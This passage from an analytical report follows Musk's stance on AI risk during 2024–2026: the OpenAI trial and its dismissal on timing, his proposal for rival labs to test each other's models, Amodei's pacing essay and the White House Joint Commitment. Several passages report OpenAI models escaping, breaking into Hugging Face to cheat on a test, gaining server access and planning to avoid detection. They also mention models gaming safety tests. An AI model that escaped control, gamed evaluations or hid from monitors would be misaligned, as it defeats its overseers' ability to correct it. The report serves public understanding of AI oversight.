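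xAI found a partner in Saudi Arabia instead. On 19 November Musk announced a data centre of 500 megawatts with Humain, the kingdom's state-backed AI company, at an investment forum in Washington where Trump also spoke (Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025)). It would start at only 50 megawatts, according to Jones (2025), in *MBS’ visit heralds in tech deals*.

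The same day, the Commerce Department allowed Humain, Musk's Saudi partner, and G42, OpenAI's partner in Abu Dhabi, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips each, the Middle East Institute (2026) reported. Because both companies got the same limit, the approval looks like general policy rather than a favour to Musk. That policy was to spread American AI infrastructure to friendly governments, and Musk, who had called for a pause in 2023, now benefited from it.

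### The proposed ban on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025, while Musk was still in government, the House of Representatives passed Trump's tax and spending bill, the "One Big Beautiful Bill". According to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*, one provision would have stopped states enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. States could not have enforced a new law like SB 1047 during that time. Congress had passed no federal law comparable to the states' AI laws, so developers would have faced few rules written specifically for AI.

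Sacks called the ban the "correct small government position" (Bloomberg Government, *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also backed it, saying it would keep "anti-innovation politicians" from interfering with American companies (MarketBeat). Senators tried to compromise by shortening the ban to five years and tying it to federal broadband money, but this failed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (Mintz, *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill*, 2025). Trump signed the bill without it on 4 July.

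On 3 June Musk called the bill a "disgusting abomination" on X because of what it would add to the federal deficit, and on 28 June he complained that it would damage "industries of the future". He also urged Congress to kill the bill, which would have killed its ban on state AI laws too. But neither of his objections was about the ban, and he made no known public statement supporting or opposing it.

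Musk had endorsed a state AI law nine months earlier, which suggests that he would dislike a ban on enforcing such laws. But the ban would also have protected xAI from rules like California's AB 2013, which xAI sued to stop that December. Musk was posting about the bill constantly to an enormous audience and could easily have posted against the ban. That he didn't is good evidence that state AI regulation was not a priority for him in mid-2025, and weak evidence that he had turned against it.

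The administration tried again to block state AI laws in December 2025, with an order telling the attorney general to challenge them. xAI benefited when the Justice Department joined its suit against Colorado over the state's AI discrimination law, but accepting help against that one law does not commit Musk to support blocking every state AI law.

### The break with Trump and the return

Musk left the government after a clash over the bill (Goldman and Gerut, 2025, *Elon Musk exits Trump administration after clash over 'big, beautiful bill'*). On 5 June the disagreement became a public quarrel. Trump suggested that the government could save money by ending its contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that Trump would have lost the election without him. He also said SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, but withdrew that threat within hours. On 11 June he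 wrote that he regretted some of his posts about Trump. In July he announced a new political party, which came to nothing.

Musk and Trump argued mainly about spending and what they owed each other, and AI safety had no visible part in the dispute. For several months afterwards, Musk had little of Trump's goodwill left to lose, but he still did not complain about the administration's approach to AI risk. Trump did not carry out his threat to cancel Musk's government contracts, and xAI won its Pentagon contract less than six weeks later.

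Trump and Musk were seen talking at a memorial service in September 2025. In November, the night before announcing the data centre with Humain, Musk attended a White House dinner for the Saudi crown prince. On 14 May 2026, Krugman (2026) criticised Trump in *Why Did Trump Take Elon Musk to China?* for bringing Musk and other executives to Beijing, arguing that their companies' interests were not those of the United States. Musk had business reasons to go, since Tesla has a large factory in Shanghai.

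Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, wrote that Trump and Xi Jinping, China's leader, had discussed guardrails for AI earlier in the year and signed nothing. There is no public account of Musk raising the subject in Beijing. After a visit in 2023, he told listeners on Twitter that he and senior Chinese officials had held productive discussions about AI's risks and the need for oversight. He was willing to publicise those talks, but a guest in a president's delegation has less freedom to do so.

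In September 2026 Musk called for American and Chinese laboratories to cooperate, according to *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026). *Trump and Xi Meet Ahead of State Dinner With Top A.I. Leaders* (Wang, 2026) listed him among the guests expected at the White House dinner for Xi on 24 September. Trump and AI company leaders signed the Joint Commitment five days later.

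By November Trump was planning to take Musk to Asia again, this time to the Philippines and China. Officials told reporters that Musk was a valuable adviser because of his economic and national security interests as head of SpaceX and Tesla (*Trump is taking Elon Musk on his Asia trip* (2026)). Two years earlier, Tegmark and the petitioners had wanted Trump to listen to Musk because Musk feared AI.

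## The lawsuit against OpenAI and what Musk said under oath, 2024–2026

Musk first sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman on 29 February 2024, in a state court in San Francisco. He claimed they had broken a "founding agreement" to develop AI as an open nonprofit for humanity's benefit, although no signed document set one out. He also asked the court to declare that GPT-4 was already AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's technology. He withdrew the suit in June, a day before a hearing on whether to dismiss it, and gave no reason.

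On 5 August he sued again, this time in federal court. His amended complaint that November added Microsoft as a defendant and xAI as a plaintiff, and alleged that OpenAI had discouraged investors from funding its rivals. Those antitrust claims were not part of the 2026 trial. By then the jury had two claims to consider, according to Fortune (2026).

The first claim was breach of charitable trust, which means taking money given for a charitable purpose and using it for something else. The second was unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. None of these claims required him to prove that AI is dangerous. A donor to a museum could sue on the same grounds if the directors turned the museum into a business for themselves.

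Musk wanted up to $134 billion, the removal of Altman and Brockman, and the reversal of the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025, Bloomberg Government reported. Three weeks before the trial, he asked for any damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI called the request a "legal ambush" meant to "recast his public narrative", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026).

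Judge Gonzalez Rogers would not let Musk's lawyers use the planned donation to win over the jury. She told them to proceed on the understanding that Musk would receive the money, or drop the case. When Steven Molo, one of his lawyers, told jurors in his closing argument that "we are not asking for money", she rebuked him and told the jurors that Musk was seeking damages, KTVU reported.

### The $97.4 billion bid

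In November 2024 Musk had also asked the judge to stop OpenAI from converting to a for-profit company while the case continued. At a hearing on 4 February 2025 she called his claim that he would suffer irreparable harm a "stretch", but said the case should go to trial, according to Fortune (2025). Six days later Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI.

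The board rejected the offer that week. Its chair, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale and called the bid Musk's latest attempt to disrupt his competition. OpenAI's lawyers added that the offer was not in the interests of its mission.

Musk's bid to buy the charity's assets with private investors fits poorly with his lawsuit, in which he was asking a judge to keep those assets away from private investors. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, raised the bid at the trial to suggest that Musk would have run OpenAI for profit, according to Piedmont Exedra.

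The bid can also be read more favourably, because OpenAI was then planning to compensate the nonprofit for giving up control, and a rival offer set a minimum price for what it should receive. Musk's lawyers told the court he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI halted the conversion, which suggests he was at least partly using it as leverage. But a higher price would also have made the conversion more expensive for xAI's main competitor. OpenAI countersued in April 2025 and called the bid a sham. The judge let the countersuit proceed (PYMNTS, *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*).

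In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control, and in October the nonprofit received 26% of a new for-profit company. At the $852 billion valuation KTVU reported during the trial, that stake was worth about $220 billion, more than twice Musk's offer, though OpenAI was worth far less when he made the offer.

### What the jury heard about extinction

Musk was the first witness and testified for more than seven hours between 28 and 30 April 2026. He argued that AGI would be safe only if the people building it were "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", Axios reported. Investors give a company a reason to hurry, but fear of a rival can hurry a nonprofit too. OpenAI had no investors in 2016 and 2017, when Musk was pressing it to catch up with Google.

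Musk described the danger much as he had since 2014. According to Fortune, he used *Terminator* as his example of a bad outcome and *Star Trek* as a good one. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) quoted him calling AI a "double-edged sword" that could cure every disease and make everyone wealthy, or kill everyone.

He also gave more detail about his quarrel with Larry Page. He said that in a private conversation he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived (Reuters' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (2026)). Musk testified that he had met President Obama in 2015 to warn him about AI. Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever said that was the meeting's purpose.

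After one of Musk's references to threats to humanity, the judge said of the jurors, "They got it. It's enough", according to a San Francisco Chronicle report relayed by SFist (2026).

On 30 April, before the jury came in, the lawyers argued over what Stuart Russell could say as Musk's expert witness. The judge had refused most of OpenAI's request to exclude his evidence as unreliable, but had excluded his opinion on how likely a catastrophe was. Musk's lawyer, Molo, had nevertheless prepared a slide mentioning the risk of a catastrophic event, and argued that the judge had ruled out only numerical estimates. She answered that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all, Piedmont Exedra reported.

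Molo protested that the risk was real and that "we all could die". The judge replied that it was ironic that his client was creating a company in the same field despite these risks. She added that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). She said a federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity, but that this was not that trial.

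Musk brought the subject up again that morning, testifying that robots had to be safe to avoid "a Terminator situation". When his lawyer asked for the worst case, he said it was "that AI kills everyone". The judge ordered him not to make such statements again. The jury therefore heard several times that Musk was afraid but heard no expert estimate of how likely a catastrophe was, which was reasonable in a case about a charity's assets.

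### His answers about xAI

Musk had admitted that xAI's for-profit structure carried some safety risk. When a lawyer asked why he had not made xAI a charity, he answered that for-profit companies "can be socially beneficial", according to Reuters. Savitt asked why he had not started another nonprofit in the eight years since leaving OpenAI. Musk replied, "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI but they stole it," Ortutay reported.

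This answer works if Musk's objection is that OpenAI broke its promises. He never told donors that xAI would be a charity, so he could run it for profit and still object to what OpenAI had done. But the answer fails on safety. If AGI is safe only when its makers don't need financial returns, then xAI is unsafe, and Musk chose its structure. Losing control of OpenAI doesn't explain why xAI needed shareholders.

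The best defence of xAI's structure is that no charity could raise the tens of billions of dollars that a frontier laboratory spends. Musk made nearly the same point to OpenAI in 2018. But OpenAI defends its own structure the same way, and Musk's side disputed that argument at the trial. While questioning Altman, Molo pointed out that Stanford had raised more than $3 billion in a year and that other nonprofits raise billions too, and suggested that OpenAI should have asked for donations.

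Savitt also got Musk to agree that xAI had not open-sourced its newest models, though Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning open source, Piedmont Exedra reported.

Musk knew or cared little about the details of safety practice. Savitt asked whether he knew what a "safety card" was, and Musk asked why it would be a card. Axios explained that this is an informal name for a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish with a major model. xAI calls its own "model cards". Savitt's term is unusual, so Musk's confusion may have been real. But when asked whether he had looked at OpenAI's public safety documents, he said he didn't think the company had credibility. He maintained that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit, a judgement about its motives that he had not checked against its tests.

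Two weeks later Jeremy Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor and OpenAI board member, testified that about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI and that, in his experience, the company had not put profit first. He had an interest in defending the company. Still, The Washington Post had reported in January that xAI had two or three safety staff, and differences in counting can't explain so large a gap.

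Musk's lawyers tried and failed to keep xAI's safety record out of the trial, according to *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial*. Savitt made little use of it at first. Axios noted on 30 April that nobody had yet mentioned Grok's racist posts or its sexualised images of real people. Savitt did suggest that xAI trained Grok on racist and sexist material. Musk replied that reading such things doesn't make you racist or sexist. That may be true of people, but a language model learns by imitating its training text, and its developers have to correct for the bad parts.

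Savitt's side then asked about distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Asked whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk said that AI companies generally do this to each other, and that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models (TechRound, citing The New York Times). He later told the court that using other AIs to "validate" your own was standard practice. This was a milder description than the one he had already accepted, since validation can mean only comparing two models' answers. He gave no figure for how much of Grok's training relied on OpenAI.

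A lawyer asked Musk why he would use OpenAI's models if he thought they were dangerous. The question was weaker than it sounds, because copying a chatbot's answers creates little of the danger Musk fears from AGI. His admission is more useful for understanding how xAI raced, because distillation lets a late starter copy some of a leader's abilities without repeating all of its research. This helps explain how xAI, founded in 2023, caught up by 2025.

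### Whether Musk sued to help xAI

OpenAI's lawyers told the jury to expect "a tale of two Elons", according to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026). They argued that Musk objected to a for-profit OpenAI only after it had succeeded without him and he had a competitor to promote. Altman attributed Musk's public attacks to "jealousy". In her closing argument, Sarah Eddy, another of OpenAI's lawyers, asked jurors why Musk had not made xAI an open-source nonprofit if he believed AGI needed one.

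Musk had asked the judge to keep evidence about xAI out of the case. She refused, saying he wanted billions of dollars "to compete with OpenAI", the Daily Journal reported. Giving the damages to OpenAI's nonprofit would have kept that money from him, but ousting Altman and undoing the restructuring would still have set OpenAI back badly as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

Musk's lawyer asked him why he had waited so long to sue. He answered that thinking someone might steal your car is not the same as the person stealing it. He said he had not objected to Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 because OpenAI limited the investors' profits, and that the "looting" came with a much larger Microsoft deal in 2023. When he learned in late 2022 that Microsoft planned to invest $10 billion, he texted Altman that it was a "bait and switch". Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad", and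 offered him the chance to buy OpenAI stock, which Musk told the court felt like a bribe.

Those messages are good evidence that Musk's grievance was real, because he sent his before he founded xAI. His Twitter post from September 2020 is further evidence. OpenAI had given Microsoft an exclusive licence to its GPT-3 model, and Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He testified that Altman had reassured him afterwards. But OpenAI can fairly say that he went to court over this only once he had a company that stood to gain.

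Other parts of the cross-examination hurt Musk as a witness but have little to do with AI risk. He conceded that he was "mistaken" when he posted in 2023 that he had given OpenAI $100 million, more than twice the real figure. He also said he had not read the "fine print" when Altman sent him the terms for the for-profit company in 2018, and Savitt pointed out that the document was four pages long.

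Brockman's testimony is more relevant to racing. He recalled that Musk, on leaving OpenAI in February 2018, told staff there was no purpose in "the sheep" dictating safety if "the wolves" did not, and that catching up mattered most. Brockman was a defendant with a stake in OpenAI that Musk's lawyer estimated could be worth more than $30 billion, but the remark fits Musk's emails from that winter.

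Either a belief that OpenAI had looted a charity or a wish to slow down a competitor would explain the lawsuit, and Musk could easily have had both motives. Offering to put xAI under the restrictions he wanted for OpenAI would have been stronger evidence of principle, but he is not known to have done so. The trial therefore considerably weakened the case that he regards nonprofit control as essential to safe AI. It cast much less doubt on his belief that AI is dangerous, because he told the court that his own company carried the risk he was complaining about, even though denying it would have helped him.

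### A verdict about dates

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found unanimously that Musk had brought both claims too late. Their finding was advisory, but the judge accepted it as the court's own and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The verdict form shows that the jurors answered only questions about the filing deadline, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust or enriched themselves unjustly, or why Musk had sued.

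The jurors gave no reasons, but Musk's 2020 post probably didn't help him. Microsoft argued that any claim he knew about before November 2021 was too late, and its lawyer stopped questioning him as soon as he confirmed writing the post. The post was evidence that his complaint was older than xAI, but also that he should have sued earlier.

Musk wrote on X that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and that there was "no question" Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. There was no ruling on the merits, so the theft remains his allegation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called Gonzalez Rogers a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a fig leaf.

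Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because whether he sued in time was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. On 26 May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on the antitrust claims (Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). As of early December, no appeal ruling is known and the dismissal stands.

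xAI has a separate case before the same appeals court. It accused OpenAI of poaching its engineers to obtain trade secrets, a judge dismissed the suit, and in August 2026 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to revive it, MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) reported.

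## Calls to slow down and the White House commitment of 2026

Musk suggested that his company and OpenAI test each other's AI models in an interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of *The Economist*, on 20 July 2026, two months after he lost his case against OpenAI. This would mean dealing with Altman, and Musk said they could put aside their differences "for the good of the world", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*.

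The next day OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an internal test. *The Economist* did not publish the interview until 23 July, so Musk's proposal looked like a response to the break-in. On 22 July he had replied "We are in the Singularity" to a summary of recent AI news that included the attack. The singularity is a hypothetical point after which AI improves too fast for people to predict or control.

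### How rivals would check each other

Under Musk's plan, the leading AI companies would hold a call every few weeks about safety and security problems. Each would also let its competitors try its new models for a week or two before release. The government would act only if someone had flagged a problem and the developer wasn't working on it. Otherwise, he said, "competitors can keep each other honest". He wanted to start immediately, because even six months was a long time at the rate AI was advancing.

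He gave more detail in mid-September at the All-In Summit, a conference in Los Angeles. 李 provides a partial transcript in Chinese in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*. Under his proposal, a developer would open its model to competitors through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to the model and receive its answers. Each competitor would then run its own safety tests and warn others about any problems it found. Musk compared this to having someone else proofread a book, since authors stop seeing their own mistakes. He also wanted companies to publish their testing tools for others to use. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (2026), the participants he had in mind were xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the leading Chinese companies.

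His best argument was that if a developer keeps adjusting a model against one set of tests, the model may learn to pass them without becoming any safer. A competitor would bring tests that the developer had never trained for, and would probably set a stricter pass mark. OpenAI would have had good reason to question xAI's own rule, which allows Grok to lie almost half the time on a test of honesty.

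Competitors would have a strong motive to look for faults, and they couldn't easily invent one, because anyone with access could repeat the test. But they could exaggerate a small fault to delay a release that threatened their sales. They might also be too lenient with each other, since every company would soon need the others to pass its own model. With only half a dozen companies taking part, leniency seems the bigger risk.

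Musk's example was the American film industry, which adopted age ratings to head off government censorship. But the industry's ratings board employs parents to rate films, and rival studios don't rate each other's work. The example is therefore a stronger argument for paid independent testers than for testing by competitors.

Developers would also worry about copying. Musk answered that they could tell from their logs if a tester was using a model's answers to train its own. He had admitted in court in April that xAI "partly" used OpenAI's technology this way, so OpenAI might doubt his assurance. Still, competitors can already buy access to most models once they go on sale, and the plan would only give them access a week or two earlier. The danger is greater with a model that its developer thinks is unsafe to release. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that Anthropic at first kept its Mythos model from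 the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. Sharing such a model with several competitors, some of them in China, would give many more people a chance to steal or misuse it.

American competition law is another obstacle because it restricts agreements between rivals that limit competition. Discussing security flaws is unlikely to cause much legal trouble, but an understanding about when each company releases its next model might. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Musk's plan mostly avoids this problem as long as competitors can only test and warn, but it would become harder to defend if they could delay a release.

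A review shortly before release also comes too late to address risks during internal testing. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during such testing, when Musk's plan gives competitors no access.

Musk didn't want government officials to review the models. He said it was "quite difficult" for someone in government who lacked deep technical understanding and wasn't working at the frontier to know whether a model should be released. Governments do struggle to hire people who can earn far more at AI companies. But xAI had agreed to let government testers try its models before release.

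The plan also depends on the officials Musk doubted. If OpenAI reported that a new version of Grok was dangerous and xAI disagreed, officials would have to decide within days which company was right, without having tested the model first. An office that could do this well could also have done the original review.

In 2023 Musk had wanted the government to be the "referee", but now he wanted the companies to referee each other. His policy position had changed, though perhaps only in what he thought should come first. At the summit he said that the companies could begin without waiting for an international meeting, and that Congress might create a regulator later.

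The Frontier Model Forum already did part of what Musk proposed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI use it to voluntarily share information about threats and vulnerabilities. xAI was not a member in July. Musk was asking for more than the forum offered, because its members don't show each other unreleased models. But trying to join would have been an easy way to start the regular conversations he said were urgent.

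### What Musk agreed with in September

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build an AI that could improve itself (Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*). Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, then gave a more than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within ten years. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the American government to help pace the development of AI that automates AI research.

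Musk's first response to Coxon was hostile. He said the resignation seemed "like a setup" and called it part of a "psy op", a psychological manipulation campaign (Legum, 2026, *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*). He soon changed his tone, said he had long been sounding the alarm, and more or less agreed that AI had a one-in-ten chance of causing extinction.

The "psy op" charge was circulating widely that month. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argued that industry insiders and political groups were promoting it to keep AI unregulated. It was a strange accusation from Musk, since Coxon's warning was much like the one he had been giving for 12 years. One in ten is at the bottom of the 10–20% range he had used before, so nothing suggests that the break-in had made him more pessimistic. But roughly agreeing with someone else's number in a post is weak evidence of his own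 estimate.

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in also alarmed him. In it, a swarm of agents (copies of a model working on their own) attacked targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. Similar but less serious incidents had happened at Anthropic, and he thought every frontier company should behave as if the break-in had been its own.

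Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working among their staff in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
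3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify that the other was complying.

Under his version of pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outsiders confirming that they had done so. He thought the 2023 proposal to pause made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and he compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models were far more informative, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

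Amodei had not joined Musk in signing the 2023 letter, but he was now asking for a slowdown. Musk replied on X, "Dario is right."

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did. Altman said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators that kind of access. The day before, he had said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, partly because of safety concerns. Musk, in his three words, promised nothing on xAI's behalf. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, fairly described those words as requiring no sacrifice from him. xAI could have offered the same access, or let a competitor test the next version of Grok, without waiting for anyone else to agree.

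Many news reports treated Musk's post as support for a slowdown. At the All-In Summit on 14 or 15 September (reports differ), he explained that he had been agreeing with Amodei about the danger, not endorsing a particular plan for regulation. "The danger of AI is very significant at this point," he said, and he thought people should believe the many Anthropic and OpenAI employees who called their own models very dangerous.

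According to 李, Musk said that during the break-in the agents had worked on Hugging Face for a week and obtained administrator access to OpenAI's servers before OpenAI noticed. He was especially troubled that records of their reasoning showed them planning how to avoid detection. He concluded that any sufficiently intelligent model seems to try to escape its restrictions, and worried about what would happen if one reached critical infrastructure or military systems. He said that disconnecting those systems from the internet might not be enough, because they still need software updates.

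This warning was more specific than most of his earlier ones, such as his 2014 remarks about demons, because he could now point to something that had happened. His remedy was still the peer review he had proposed in July, which would delay each release by a week or two but not limit how fast a company could improve its models.

Musk also mocked his competitors for saying that AI had a 10% chance of destroying humanity while asking investors how many shares they wanted. Anthropic was then preparing a listing that might raise up to $100 billion, 凤凰网 reported. But SpaceX, which had a large AI business, had sold shares to the public three months earlier, and Musk himself had just roughly accepted the 10% figure.

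President Trump rejected pacing altogether. He had already said it would hand China an advantage, and on 14 September he called the warnings a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Three days later, Grech wrote that neither Altman nor Musk had said a word in defence of the position they had taken. That overlooks Musk's remarks at the summit, where he repeated that the danger was real, although he did not defend pacing there.

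### The Joint Commitment of 29 September

Two weeks later Musk was at the White House with Amodei, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and other executives. Trump took questions with the executives behind him, then released a one-page Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which he called "morally binding". Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

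The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon* describes four layers of control in each company:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team makes sure that these controls and the monitoring work.
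- An outside auditor or evaluator independently assesses the same thing.
- An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the auditors and the internal teams.

The design resembles financial auditing, in which a company keeps its own books, an outside firm checks them and a committee of directors hears about any problems. In finance, a company that cheats can face prosecution and shareholder lawsuits, but nobody announced any way to enforce the AI commitment. Asked why the public should trust the companies to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people." He also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools.

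The commitment contains neither Musk's main idea nor Amodei's. Under the four layers, competitors don't test each other's models, and no company has to slow down. An auditor could report that all of a company's controls were working while the company improved its models as fast as it could. Outside auditors are a step towards Amodei's evaluators, but an auditor who visits once a year would see much less than an evaluator who works there every day.

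The independent committee may be a weak check at SpaceX, where Musk has enough votes to choose the directors. Zuckerberg has similar power at Meta. Even an honest, well-informed director may hesitate to overrule someone who can replace them. The internal layers depend on managers listening to their staff. Duball cites a New York Times report, published on the day of the lunch, that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the break-in.

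xAI had more to do than the other developers to live up to the document, given its tiny safety team and its late safety reports. Signing was therefore a more meaningful promise from xAI than from Anthropic, provided that xAI meant to keep it. The first sign afterwards was poor, because SpaceX missed the New York City Council's hearing six days later. That didn't break the commitment, but it is not how a company behaves when it welcomes outside scrutiny.

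### The bill the Senate blocked

On the day of the lunch, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a law with mandatory AI safety rules. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the law would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. It would also require frontier developers to have safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

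Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, objected, so the Senate never voted on Warner's bill. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority. He preferred a role for "independent judges" and also wanted a federal law to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He was working on his own bill about catastrophic AI risks with the Republican majority leader, John Thune, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Another Republican, Josh Hawley, called that day for mandatory testing before release. The disagreement was at least partly about what kind of law to pass.

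| Proposal | Who checks | When | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's peer review | Competing AI companies | A week or two before release | None, unless a company ignores a problem and the government acts |
| Amodei's first step | Outside evaluators working inside the company | Continuously, including during training | Voluntary, but Amodei wants governments to require it |
| Joint Commitment | Outside auditors, company staff and directors | During training and use | None |
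| Warner's bill | A board in the Commerce Department | At least 45 days before release | Enforceable standards, had it passed |

Warner's board is much closer to the regulator Musk described to the governors in 2017 than to anything he proposed in 2026. His July objection to government reviewers applies to the board, because officials would examine new models. They would also have three to six times as long as he wanted to give competitors. But he had said in September that more regulation might become necessary and that Congress might set up a regulator. Given those remarks, he could support or oppose a bill like Warner's without contradicting himself.

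xAI's signature doesn't settle the question either. The Joint Commitment says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which a company could sign whether it hoped for a law next month or never. Trump, who signed the same page, opposes federal legislation.

### Whether the warnings are a smokescreen

Several critics thought the companies were using safety to serve themselves. Legum called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no sign that Anthropic was holding back its own models. He quoted the investor Roger McNamee, who suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were panicking because Chinese companies were offering similar abilities at a fraction of the price just as both hoped to sell shares. McNamee thought they wanted the government to ban their open-source competitors in the name of safety.

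McNamee's theory doesn't fit Musk's plan very well, since Musk wanted to include the leading Chinese companies in the testing and did not ask for a ban. His commercial interests also conflict. Slower progress at the frontier would help Grok catch up, but SpaceX earns a large part of its revenue by renting computing power to Anthropic, which may need less of it if it trains its models more slowly.

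Legum's more direct point was that xAI, in the same week that Musk was telling people to take AI's dangers seriously, asked a federal court for a second time to block a Minnesota law restricting the use of AI to make nude images of people without their consent. A lower court had already refused to block it. The law doesn't concern extinction risk, and xAI has also fought rules on other subjects. But the challenge is still odd, because xAI's chatbot had caused an international scandal by digitally undressing strangers in images.

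Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied to the cynics that leaders of AI companies had given the same warnings before they had companies to promote. To show that researchers with no stake in these companies were worried too, he cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 people who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

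The timing argument works well for Musk. He was warning about AI more than a year before he co-founded OpenAI and nine years before he founded xAI, so it is hard to believe he invented the fear to sell SpaceX shares in 2026. But he could sincerely believe in the risk and still propose the remedy that suits him, and Alexander's evidence doesn't help judge whether he did.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but objected to letting the industry police itself. He argued that companies racing for customers and investors' money have strong reasons to cut corners, and he thought regulation could change those reasons. This objection is stronger against Musk's plan than against Amodei's, because Amodei wanted governments to require independent evaluators, whereas Musk's plan left the companies to do the inspecting themselves. Alex Pascal of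 Harvard's Berkman Klein Center criticised the Joint Commitment on similar grounds, saying that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race would reduce the risks.

The commitment also had defenders. Zuckerberg told reporters, "this is a start." Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation but noted that it left questions unanswered. Voluntary rules are faster to agree on than laws, since the companies settled theirs over lunch while senators who all said they were worried could not agree on a bill.

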